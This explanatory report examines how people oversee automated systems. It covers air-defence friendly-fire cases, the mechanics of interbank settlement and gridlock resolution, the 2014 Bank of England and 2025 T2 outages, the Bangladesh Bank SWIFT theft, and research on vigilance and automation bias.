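### What a human decision prevented

| Case | Who or what fired | Time to decide | Wrong or missing input | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain of an Aegis cruiser ordered the launch | Just under 4 minutes | Crew reports of a descending military aircraft | The captain, or crew who checked the altitude |
| Tornado, 2003 | A Patriot crew, probably in semi-automatic mode | About 1 minute | A missile label and no IFF reply | The crew, or headquarters with better communications |
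| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot in automatic mode, after an order to ready the launchers | Unclear | A false or misclassified missile track | The tactical director, or the crew by aborting the interceptor |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A launcher operator | About 10 seconds, by the Guards' account | A direction wrong by 107 degrees | The operator, or the command centre if the message had arrived |
| F/A-18, 2024 | The captain of an Aegis cruiser ordered the launch | Unclear | Failed IFF and a belief that friendly aircraft had landed | The captain, crew or carrier group's staff |

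People decided to fire in four of these five cases, and in the fifth a person gave an order without realising it would cause a launch. Requiring approval did not prevent any of the losses. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent evidence with which to challenge the computer. The Vincennes crew had more time and did have such evidence, but misread it. Approval is a useful check only when the person giving it has information unaffected by the original error, and enough time and training to use it.

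These cases cannot show how often people correctly refuse to fire, because a decision not to fire rarely leads to a public inquiry. Gettysburg's third target may be an example, but neither Air Force Times nor TWZ reports that anyone recognised the jet as friendly. The Air Force's approval rule after April 2003 is no better as evidence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but it launched no more missiles at all, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks that if Iraq had fired more, approval would often have come too late.

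## How interbank settlement systems move money

People control payments between banks mainly by choosing settings beforehand and by stepping in while a payment is still waiting to settle. Central banks do not ask an official to approve each payment the way an air-defence crew might approve each launch.

### From message to finality

When someone in Britain buys a house, their bank might send £300,000 to the seller's bank through CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for large or urgent payments. CHAPS uses real-time gross settlement (RTGS), which settles payments one by one, as banks submit them, in central-bank money. This is the money banks hold in their accounts at the central bank. More than 30 institutions use CHAPS directly, and several thousand others pay through one of them, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement*.

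The Bank of England (2018) describes the route a payment takes. To pay £300,000, the buyer's bank sends a message over SWIFT, a network for payment instructions. SWIFT stores the message and sends a copy to the Bank of England, where a computer checks that it is valid and not a duplicate. The payment must also fit within the buyer's bank's balance and any limits that bank has set. If it does, the computer moves the money from the buyer's bank's account to the seller's bank's account. SWIFT forwards the full message to the seller's bank only after the money has moved, and the seller's bank then credits its customer.

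The Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* (2025) defines which points in this sequence have legal effect. Once the payment's status changes to "settling", nobody, including the paying bank, can revoke it. When the status changes to "settled", the payment has finality, meaning nobody can undo it. The manual sets different points for when the Bank is running a backup system.

Finality makes mistakes expensive. If the buyer's bank added a zero and sent £3 million instead of £300,000, the message would still be valid, and the bank would have to ask the receiving bank to return the money in a new payment. By then the receiving bank might have used the money to pay a third bank. But finality also lets the receiving bank spend the money immediately, because nobody can take it back.

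### Settling at the end of the day

Most large-value payment systems once added up each bank's payments and settled only the difference at the end of the day. If bank A's customers sent 300 million to bank B's customers and 220 million came back, A paid B 80 million. This net settlement needs little money, but it leaves banks in debt to one another for hours. If A failed at noon, after B had credited its customers, B would still be owed 80 million and might then be unable to pay bank C. Ates, Bech and colleagues (2025) recount in *Auction-based liquidity saving mechanisms* how the collapse of Germany's Herstatt Bank in 1974 exposed the dangers of deferred settlement.

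RTGS prevents these debts from building up, but A may now need the full 300 million if its payments go first. *How much liquidity would a liquidity-saving mechanism save* (Byck and Heijmans, 2020) shows how large the difference can be. In 2018, banks in the main part of Canada's old payment system had about C$29.1 billion of credit available during the day, backed by only C$5.2 billion of collateral. Under RTGS, the same credit would need C$29.1 billion of collateral.

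Britain still uses net settlement for smaller payments. In 2018 the Faster Payments system, which handles most online transfers, settled between banks three times each business day. Its members set aside cash beforehand to cover the most they could owe. CHAPS handled about 0.5 per cent of UK payments by number but 93 per cent by value.

### Why nobody approves each payment

The Bank of England replaced the core of its RTGS system on 28 April 2025. Payment Expert's *Bank of England's renewed RTGS posts strong first months* (2025) reports that the new system handled up to 295,000 payments in a day. Over a 12-hour day, that is an average of nearly seven a second. If each payment took an official 30 seconds to check, the Bank would need about 205 officials checking payments at once.

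Even with those people, the Bank would have little basis for a decision. An official could see that a message was valid and that the payer had enough money, but the computer already checks both. Only the paying bank and its customer can know whether £3 million should have been £300,000. The Bank of England's *Functionality of the new RTGS service* rules out monitoring transactions before they settle and sets out a plan to give banks detailed data afterwards. A useful human check therefore has to happen at the paying bank before settlement.

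### Gridlock

Banks A, B and C each hold 30 million. A owes B 100 million, B owes C 100 million, and C owes A 100 million. Each bank is 70 million short, so none can pay. But if all three payments settle simultaneously, each bank sends and receives 100 million and still has its original 30 million.

Bech and Soramäki (2001), in *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems*, call this a gridlock, because the only obstacle is the requirement to settle payments one at a time. If C owed A nothing, A would end at −70 however the computer combined the payments. Bech and Soramäki call that a deadlock, and only more money or new payments can resolve it.

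Lending 70 million to any one bank would also clear the gridlock. A could borrow it and pay B, B could pay C, and C could pay A, which would then repay the loan. But A would bear the cost of a loan that helped all three banks, so each bank has a reason to wait for another to borrow. Martin and McAndrews (2008), in *An Economic Analysis of Liquidity-Saving Mechanisms*, compare such banks to two comic-strip gentlemen who each insist that the other go first. Rules can discourage waiting, and in 2018 the Bank of England expected certain CHAPS banks to settle half of their day's payments by value before noon, 75 per cent by 3 p.m. and 90 per cent by 5 p.m.

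### Choosing which payments to settle

Most queues are less tidy than a circle of three equal payments, and the computer has to choose which ones to settle together. Let v be the value of each payment, and let x be 1 if it settles now and 0 if it waits. The problem is to:

maximise the sum of v × x over all queued payments

so that, for every bank, opening balance − payments sent + payments received ≥ 0

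Each queued payment either settles or waits, so 30 payments give 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and every extra payment doubles the number. Computer scientists class the problem of finding the best combination as NP-complete. With every known method that guarantees the best answer, the time needed can grow explosively as the queue lengthens, and a settlement system cannot stop for long.

Bech and Soramäki make the problem much easier by adding a restriction: each bank's payments must settle in a fixed order. Banks wanted this anyway, because they were reluctant to let anyone else decide which of their payments went first. The algorithm, which Denmark's central bank developed with the Technical University of Denmark, then has three steps:

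1. Include every queued payment.
2. Calculate each bank's balance as if they all settled. If no balance is below zero, settle them.
3. Otherwise, pick any bank whose balance is below zero, remove the last payment in its queue, and return to step 2.

In this example, banks A, B and C each hold 30 million. In order, A owes 100 million to B and 80 million to C, B owes 100 million to C and 20 million to A, and C owes 100 million to A and 60 million to B.

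| Payment removed | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | 70 | 50 |
| A's 80 to C | 50 | 70 | −30 |
| C's 60 to B | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Removing A's payment leaves C short of funds, so the system removes one of C's payments too. The remaining four payments settle together, moving 320 million between banks that hold only 90 million in total.

The algorithm never removes a payment that could have settled. It counts every payment a bank could still receive, and if the bank still cannot cover its whole queue, the last payment has to wait. For the same reason, the order in which the computer deals with short banks does not matter. The result is the largest possible set of payments by both number and value.

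The fixed order can reduce the amount settled, though. If C's payment of 60 came before its payment of 100, the algorithm would remove the 100 first. That would leave A short, then B, then C, until every payment had been removed. Swapping two payments in one bank's queue would reduce the total settled from 320 million to zero, with the same payments and balances.

Bech and Soramäki tested the algorithm on 64 days of Danish payments and 100 days of Finnish payments. When banks had very little money, it cut delays by up to half in the Danish simulations but by only about a tenth in the Finnish ones, where gridlock was rarer. When money was plentiful, it made little difference. The simulations assumed that banks would submit the same payments at the same times with or without the algorithm. Bech and Soramäki's shorter *Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems* (2001) reports that the algorithm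 was written for Denmark's new system, KRONOS, which started on 19 November 2001.

### Every two minutes in London

Since April 2013, CHAPS has had a liquidity-saving mechanism, an algorithm that settles queued payments together. The Bank of England's *Liquidity Saving Mechanism User Guide* (2021) explains how it worked before the 2025 renewal. Banks marked each payment as urgent or non-urgent. Urgent payments settled immediately if the bank had the money and its own limits allowed. Non-urgent payments waited in a queue. Every two minutes the computer paused urgent settlement, for 20 seconds on average, and looked for queued payments to settle together.

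Each offsetting cycle considered up to 500 payments per bank, taken from the top of its sorted queue, and left the rest for the next cycle. The main algorithm removed payments from the bottom of an overdrawn bank's list, much as Bech and Soramäki's does. In alternate cycles, the computer considered only two banks at a time. It also varied the sorting, putting the oldest, smallest or largest payments first within each priority level, so that an unlucky order did not keep blocking the same payments.

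The guide illustrates the saving with two banks, A and B. A starts with £400 and has to pay B £50, £70 and £200, or £320 in total. B starts with £200 and has to pay A £50, £80 and £100, or £230 in total. A sends its £50 payment as urgent. The other five settle together, with £270 going to B and £230 to A, so A's balance falls by another £40 and it has used £90 of its own money. If B had waited to receive all of A's payments before sending any, A would have needed £320. The saving is therefore £230, or 72 per cent. The guide gives £210 and 68 per cent, which do not match the payments it lists.

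Even the corrected figure depends on how B would have behaved without the mechanism. If the banks had taken turns paying in the order listed, A would have needed £190, and the saving would have been only £100.

According to the guide, the mechanism reduced the money banks needed during the day across CHAPS by about 20 to 30 per cent in 2019. Ates and colleagues cite earlier estimates of around 20 per cent, but add that the saving fell to almost nothing after quantitative easing, central banks' large-scale buying of bonds, left banks with plenty of money. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because banks still held £492 billion at the Bank of England in February 2018. They may measure different things, since a bank can use less of its balance during the day without holding a smaller balance.

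The Bank planned a better offsetting algorithm, more real-time data and simpler urgency categories for the system it launched in 2025. The Bank's outline of the new functions includes no cycle length or limit on payments per bank, so the two-minute cycle and the 500-payment cap may no longer apply.

### What people control

The 2021 guide gives banks many ways to influence settlement. The Bank of England has broader powers under the 2025 manual.

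| Control | Who uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Paying bank | Makes a payment urgent or moves it up the queue |
| Reserved balance | Paying bank | Keeps some money for urgent payments |
| Limits | Paying bank | Cap how much more it can send than it has received, from one bank or from all of them |
| Brake | Paying bank | Blocks all payments to a particular bank |
| Value cap | Paying bank | Stops any payment above a chosen size until someone releases it |
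| Hold or cancellation | Paying bank | Stops a payment that is still in the queue |
| Forced settlement | Paying bank | Overrides the bank's own limits and caps |
| Timetable | Bank of England | Changes opening hours, without notice if necessary |
| Suspension | Bank of England | Makes later payment messages to or from a bank void |

A value cap involves a person in the few payments large enough to justify the delay. Forced settlement can override the cap, but it cannot make a payment the bank lacks the money to cover. The balance check therefore works somewhat like a trip in a chemical plant, because a bank's staff can change the settings around it but cannot switch it off.

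Some combinations of settings can also cause trouble. If a bank directs all incoming money to its reserve for urgent payments when it has nothing available for non-urgent ones, none of its non-urgent payments will settle, even though money keeps arriving. The guide calls this "headroom headlock". Banks must also prepare a set of limits and other settings for emergencies, such as losing access to the system.

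Longer opening hours will make such preparation more important. In 2018 CHAPS was open from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and could stay open until 8 p.m. in an emergency. RegAlert's *The first meeting of the RTGS CHAPS Industry Forum* (2026) reports that the Bank plans to open at 1:30 a.m. from 2027 and to be able to settle payments almost around the clock by 2028. Banks would then need night staff or more automation to manage their balances. Researchers have begun testing language models for this job.

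### How Canada's banks created gridlock on purpose

Canada launched a new RTGS system, Lynx, on 30 August 2021. It had two payment streams, only one of which had a gridlock-resolving algorithm, and banks sent almost everything through that one. Unlike CHAPS, Lynx did not let banks choose to queue a payment. A payment waited only if the bank had too little money in that stream. Because of quantitative easing, banks had more than enough there every morning, so there were few queued payments for the algorithm to settle.

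*How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity* (Garratt, Lu and Tian, 2023) describes how the banks got around this. The operator, Payments Canada, held daily support sessions where it pointed out how much money was in the system and how little the banks were using the queue. On 16 September all the major banks moved some of their money out of the main stream so that their payments would queue and the algorithm would settle them together.

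An example with two banks and invented costs illustrates the reasoning. Keeping enough money in the stream costs a bank 10, moving it out costs 4, and waiting for the algorithm costs 3. If only one bank moves its money out, it pays 4 instead of 10, because it can use the other bank's payment to make its own. If both move their money out, both also have to wait for the algorithm, so each pays 7. Moving the money out is therefore cheaper whatever the other bank does, and both banks end up better off than if they had both left it in. Higher costs for waiting or for moving money could change this conclusion.

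Garratt and colleagues report that the banks' balances in the main stream fell by 76 per cent, although their averages for the weeks just before and after the change, C$88.2 billion and C$12.8 billion, imply a fall of about 86 per cent. But most of that money had been idle. The amount banks drew on during the day fell only from C$24.9 billion to C$21.9 billion, a difference that could be due to chance. The value settled for each dollar drawn on rose by 15 per cent, a much smaller gain but one less likely to be due to chance.

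In return, the share of payments by value that had to queue rose from 14 to 32 per cent. The average dollar settled about 20 minutes later, and the system took about 50 minutes longer to complete 60 per cent of the day's value.

The algorithm still responded to any set of balances and payments as engineers had specified, but the banks chose the balances. Simulations like Bech and Soramäki's, which hold banks' behaviour constant, would not have shown the change. Garratt and colleagues conclude that systems should let banks queue payments voluntarily, as CHAPS does. Staff would then not have to move money around to trigger the algorithm, although payments would not necessarily settle faster. Martin and McAndrews found that a queue can make settlement slower than plain RTGS, because banks that would otherwise have paid early choose to wait.

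### Paying banks to supply the money

Settlement systems usually start with the money banks have made available and select payments it can cover, as CHAPS does. An experimental design from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, starts instead with all the payments that have queued over ten minutes, then uses an auction to determine whether banks will supply the money to settle them together. Banks that would receive more than they send offer a fee, and banks that would send more than they receive request one. Ates and colleagues count the auction as successful if the offers are at least as large as the requests.

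If one bank asks for £6 to supply money and two others offer £8 and £4 to receive it, the offers total £12 and the auction succeeds. The total fee is £9, halfway between the amounts requested and offered. The receiving banks split it in proportion to their offers, so they pay £6 and £3. Each pays less than it offered, and the supplying bank gets more than it asked for.

Ates and colleagues simulated these auctions with two days of real payments from each of four systems: Peru's, South Africa's, Switzerland's and a regional one for southern Africa. Between 62 and 100 per cent of the auctions succeeded, compared with 1 to 2 per cent when banks could not charge a fee. The gap arose partly because the researchers assumed that supplying each unit of money cost more than the benefit of settling each unit of payments, and because a single unwilling bank could block the whole group when there were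 no fees. The bidders were computer models, so the results do not show how bank treasurers would bid.

The savings would be modest even if every auction succeeded. Settling all the payments from each ten-minute period together would reduce the money needed by 0.3 to 4.8 per cent compared with ordinary RTGS. If banks submitted only payments that formed part of a circle, the saving would be 2.6 to 12.2 per cent, but they would have to know in advance which payments those were.

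In a live auction, banks would also have to respond to a new proposal every ten minutes, whereas in CHAPS they set limits in the morning and adjust them occasionally. The Swiss simulations included more than 100 auctions a day, so treasurers there would probably write bidding rules in advance and let software place the bids.

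## Settlement outages, fraud and manual recovery

A settlement system can run for years without anyone approving a payment. When it fails, people have to work out what went wrong and which payments have already settled. The longest outages at the Bank of England and in the euro area lasted most of a working day, largely because working this out took so long.

### London, 20 October 2014

The Bank of England's RTGS system failed on the morning of 20 October 2014, after five years of 100 per cent availability. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015), which the Bank commissioned, traces the failure to three software defects. They had entered the system over the previous 18 months with the liquidity-saving mechanism and with software for a new backup. One was in the procedure for adding and removing member banks, which programmers had changed that spring to prepare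 for a switch in October.

On Friday 17 October, staff replaced one member of CHAPS with that member's subsidiary, which meant adding one name to the list of members and deleting another. The Bank considered this routine, but it had not removed a member since 2008, before the big software changes. To test the new list, every member exchanged £1 payments with the subsidiary. Nobody tested payments between existing members, and the system failed at 6:02 on Monday when one of them tried to pay another.

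Alarms alerted staff immediately, and they had identified the cause by 7:32. But one of the defects had made the system start settling urgent payments again, so staff could not be sure which payments had gone through. They decided to check every bank's position before changing anything. They had no prepared method, so they had to write, review and test seven database queries that day. The check took 165 minutes instead of the expected 60 to 90, and the balances were correct.

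Staff then removed the remaining traces of the departed bank. At 14:10 they released 157 payments that had been stuck since the morning, and all of them settled within three seconds. By 15:15, a little over nine hours after the failure, every bank could submit payments normally. The Bank kept the system open until 20:00 instead of closing at 16:20, and it settled 142,759 payments worth £289.3 billion over the whole day. That total overstates the amount delayed, because it includes payments that banks would have sent late in the afternoon anyway.

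Staff settled one group of payments by hand because CLS, a system for settling foreign-exchange trades, needed sterling from its members before Asian markets closed. Banks faxed their payment instructions from 8:24, and the last payment was complete by 9:51, which was still too late for the normal deadlines in South Korea and Australia. When the main system restarted, CLS received 22 duplicates and had to work out which payments staff had already settled by hand.

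House buyers had no such arrangement. The Law Society surveyed solicitors whose clients were affected, and 30 per cent of the 157 respondents reported that sales did not complete until the next day or later. Deloitte estimated from this that about 700 sales might have been that late, but warned that the sample was not representative.

### Why the Bank did not use its backup

The backup, called MIRS, ran on separate equipment at SWIFT. It needed up to two and a half hours to start, and could then process a peak day's payments in another two and a half. Sir Jon Cunliffe, the deputy governor leading the response, asked about it soon after 8:31. Staff told him the main system should be working by about 11:30, so switching seemed to offer little advantage. The estimate later slipped to 12:30 and then to 14:15, but at each stage the repair seemed almost finished.

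Staff had other reasons to avoid MIRS, which had no liquidity-saving mechanism and ran in a single data centre. They also feared that returning to the main system before the weekend would risk manual errors, so switching to MIRS on Monday could have meant a week on it. The Bank had designed MIRS for a catastrophic loss of the main system and had not considered using it when the equipment worked but the data might be wrong.

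Deloitte concluded that repairing the main system was the right decision, but that switching to MIRS early could have reduced the harm to house buyers and others. By the Bank's figures, a switch at 8:30 would have had MIRS running by 11:00 and could have cleared the backlog by about 13:30. House sales normally complete by 13:00, so many would have been late but could still have gone through that day.

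The Bank also came close to losing the option of using MIRS. Starting MIRS and processing the payments would take five hours, so the Bank had to decide by 15:00 to finish by 20:00. At 14:20, managers agreed to reconsider at 15:15, 15 minutes after that deadline, if the main system was still down. Staff had prepared MIRS by 13:00, which might have saved some time, but the margin was still very thin.

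### The euro area, 27 February 2025

T2, the euro area's real-time gross settlement system, and T2S, which settles securities trades, both stopped on 27 February 2025 when a storage component and the mechanism meant to take over from it failed together. The manufacturer called this combination unprecedented, according to the summary of the European Central Bank's post-mortem in its *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*.

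Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that crisis managers first blamed the database that the two systems shared. Moving to the backup site would have copied any database errors there, so the managers put off the move while staff searched transactions for the mistake. They established only in the afternoon that the fault was in the hardware, not the database. The move began shortly before 16:00 and finished at 17:15, and settlement resumed at 18:00.

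At 11:30 the managers had opened an emergency channel for critical payments, but banks had to submit every transaction manually. A few dozen payments went through it, and the rest waited in the queue. The systems stayed open until midnight, and staff worked until early morning to clear most of the backlog. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, still received their welfare payments late, and many salaries and pensions in Austria were also late.

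The post-mortem set out 20 actions on monitoring, continuity, decisions and communication. One problem was that staying open later at the central bank does not help a commercial bank whose own systems have to close. Körner (2026), in *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, reports that just over 100 institutions answered an ECB survey on such delays, and that more than half could cope with one until at least 22:00. The ECB is now working out how long before 22:00 its managers must start preparing to finish the day on the emergency system.

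Published figures for the outage's length range from seven to ten hours, partly because they cover different services. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, puts the start at 8:07 for T2S and 10:15 for T2 in *Treatment of settlement fails with respect to the CSDR penalty mechanism* (2025). Counting to 18:00 gives 9 hours 53 minutes for T2S and 7 hours 45 minutes for T2, which agrees with Körner's rounded figures of ten and eight. The ECB's annual report gives ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S, apparently swapping the two. The length also depends on which start and end times are used. The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday* reports that T2S closed its communication channels at 10:06 and reopened them at 18:20, which would make its outage a little over eight hours.

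### October 2020, and the updates since

T2's predecessor, TARGET2, had a similar failure on 23 October 2020. According to BTW Media, engineers preparing to install new network switches changed a setting that triggered a defect in the equipment's software. The manufacturer had known about the defect since May but had not mentioned it in the manuals or release notes. The fault disabled both sites in the active region, so the nearby backup could not take over, and the emergency channel was also unavailable. Managers spent almost six hours on the problem before deciding at 20:30 to move to another region. Payment messaging fully resumed at 1:20 the next morning.

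The ECB asked Deloitte to review this and four other major incidents from that year (Deloitte, 2021) and accepted all the resulting recommendations (ECB, 2021). BTW Media reports that the review found 40 problems, 17 of them high priority. Engineers had nowhere to test network changes before making them on the live system, and managers had no clear deadline for deciding to switch sites. The central banks drew up 155 remedial actions and had completed more than 90 per cent of the planned measures by the end of 2023. When T2 failed in 2025, the emergency channel worked, which was an improvement, but managers again took nearly six hours to begin moving to the backup site.

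Smaller failures have followed software updates. In November 2025, programmers changed the format of a log to make it easier to read, and the new version used so much processing power that T2 slowed severely for almost five hours, according to Körner's *Operational matters* (2026). T2 then had two short outages, on 29 June and 6 July 2026, both in the early hours, when few customers were waiting for money. The second lasted about 40 minutes, and the ECB attributed both to a recent update, according to Reuters' *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week*.

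### The two-hour standard

International principles for payment systems, written by committees of central banks and securities regulators, call for operators to be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of that day. In the three long outages, recovery took many hours longer than the two-hour target, and settlement met the end-of-day target only because the central banks extended the day.

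| Outage | From failure to settling on a remedy | From then to normal settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2014 | About 4½ hours | About 4¾ hours |
| TARGET2, 2020 | Almost 6 hours | Almost 5 hours |
| T2, 2025 | Almost 6 hours | About 2 hours |

In 2025 the move to the backup site and the restart alone took about two hours, so managers could have met the standard only by ordering the move as soon as T2 failed. The Bank of England's backup, MIRS, could not have met it because it could take two and a half hours to start. During a different TARGET2 incident in August 2020, a move to a site in the same region took 58 minutes, although some services took longer to return. A move that fast would leave about an hour for diagnosis.

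Designers could make the switch automatic, and for simple hardware faults they often do. T2's failed component had backups that should have taken over without anyone's help. A fault that may have damaged the records is harder to handle automatically. The computer normally uses the recorded balances to check whether a payment is valid and whether the bank has enough money. If those balances are wrong, the checks could approve payments that should not settle, and finality makes these hard to reverse. Someone has to establish that the records are sound before the checks can safely resume.

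Much of that work can be prepared in advance. Deloitte recommended that the Bank of England write its checking queries beforehand and make MIRS safe enough to start while repairs continued. Staff would still have to judge whether the records were sound, but customers would not have to wait for the full repair.

### A few dozen out of 431,000

T2 settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day in 2025. If the emergency channel handled 50 payments, it handled about one for every 8,600 that T2 settles on an average day. This comparison exaggerates how slow people are, because the channel was open for only part of the day and only to critical payments. Full manual operation would still be unworkable. If one person entered each payment and another checked it, and each payment took the pair two minutes, they would complete 240 in an eight-hour day. T2 would need about 1,800 such pairs, and more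 than 120 just for the payments marked urgent, which are about 7 per cent of the total. A chemical plant is also difficult to run by hand, but it has far fewer valves to operate than T2 has payments to process.

Manual settlement is useful because payments vary so much in size. The average T2 payment in 2025 was €4.5 million, but half were for less than €6,770. Settling a few large payments, such as those to CLS, can keep a disruption from spreading to other markets. Prioritising these payments leaves pensions and welfare payments in the queue, because each is small and there are too many to enter by hand.

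### Obeying the thieves

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's network stole money from the central bank without an outage. They used its SWIFT connection to send 35 instructions for payments totalling $951 million from its dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. SWIFT authenticated the instructions as messages from Bangladesh Bank.

The New York Fed initially rejected the instructions because they lacked details of the intermediary banks. The hackers learned from the rejection what was missing, added the details and tried again. This time, five payments worth $101 million went through.

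Luck and human review limited the loss. Some of the money was bound for a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared in an unrelated entry on a US sanctions list. The match led staff in New York to look more closely, and 30 payments worth about $850 million were never sent. Deutsche Bank, an intermediary for a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, questioned the spelling "Fandation" in the recipient's name, and that money was recovered. The other four payments, worth $81 million, reached Manila.

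Bangladesh Bank had its own check, a printer that produced a paper record of its SWIFT messages. The hackers disabled it, and staff assumed it had an ordinary fault. The theft began on a Thursday evening, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time staff got the printer working and saw New York's queries, the New York Fed had closed for its own weekend. The following Monday was a holiday in Manila, and most of the $81 million left the accounts there on Tuesday.

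An official approving each message in New York might have stopped the theft, but only by checking more than the format and the available balance. A central bank was suddenly sending millions of dollars to private accounts in Manila, and a fixed rule comparing payments with the customer's past behaviour could also have flagged this. Bangladesh Bank's staff needed a record that the hackers could not suppress. SWIFT later introduced daily reports that reach banks through a separate channel, so staff can compare them with the payments they meant to send.

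## How well people supervise automated systems

Bangladesh Bank's staff assumed a printer failure was an ordinary fault, and FirstEnergy's operators assumed the grid was healthy because their alarms were silent. Psychologists have studied mistakes like these since the 1940s. Many of their experiments found that people are poor at catching the rare errors of a machine that usually works, although they often do better overall with the machine than without it. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks. Results from working operators are fewer and less consistent.

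### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of the problem. A psychologist at University College London, she wrote mainly about process plants, and her argument has three premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.
2. Taking over requires skill and knowledge that people keep only by using them, and automation removes most of the occasions for doing so.
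3. Until something goes wrong, the operator has to watch for rare faults, which people cannot do attentively for long.

Therefore, the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator will be when it fails, so the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that after years of only monitoring, the expert may have become a novice again, and has to take over just when something has gone wrong with the process and controlling it needs more skill than usual. The expert also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do this. Operators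 of the first automated plants had learned their skills under manual control, which later generations would never have had the chance to do.

Even an attentive operator cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more information than a person can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, it may keep opening a valve wider to make up for a leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to fail obviously.

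Her paper is an argument built on other people's research, and each premise needs its own evidence. Researchers have tested the third most thoroughly.

### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth how long airborne radar operators could usefully watch a screen. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved around a blank face one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

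Bainbridge cited this research for her claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. That overstates Mackworth's result, since a watcher whose accuracy has dropped by a tenth still catches many of the signals. In the late 1970s the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, and they took longer to notice signals as the session went on. Both tests presented at least 20 signals an hour. A plant operator may wait years for a serious fault, so neither test shows how well attention lasts in that job.

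Operators usually have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simulated flight in which they steered and managed fuel by hand. A computer watched the gauges and corrected most faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the missed faults. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people did it very well, whatever the computer's reliability. This suggests that they were able to watch the gauges but gave their attention to the other tasks.

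Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a similar experiment with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the computer caught either 14 or 9. People whose computer alternated between these two levels were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. People whose computer stayed at one level caught far fewer, with no significant difference between the two levels. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, they improved but never caught up with the first group. The researchers suggest that people form an opinion of a consistent machine early and then stop revising it.

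### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 80 students in a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka gives detailed results in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave wrong instructions for 6. The students who had it knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

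| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong instructions from the aid | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it caught 97 per cent of the same events. (The report's text gives 65 per cent for the first figure, which does not match its own average.) Students with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable when the true figure was 94, so they had not simply overrated it. Errors were more common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

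The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about modern cockpits. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If errors on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as errors on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a plant or a cockpit, the difference could easily be larger.

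The problem affects experts as well as students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of computerised aircraft in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error, and Skitka lists this work among the studies that found such errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also found automation bias in both novices and experts.

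Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a military task with a much larger sample of 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent at intermediate familiarity, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar.

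Horowitz (2026) expects that automation bias may decline as people learn more about AI. Horowitz and Kahn's 2023 results suggest that a little knowledge could first make it worse. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of familiarity, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this pattern. They also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their percentages are not error rates. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, so they had good reason to take advice. Trained operators should have more confidence in their own judgement, and participants who did better in the practice rounds switched less often.

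### Alarms that are nearly always false

Bainbridge's answer to poor human vigilance was to let automatic alarms do the watching. Rare events make this difficult too. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of real events and sounds falsely in 1 per cent of other cases, and that one case in 10,000 is real:

share of alarms that are real = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

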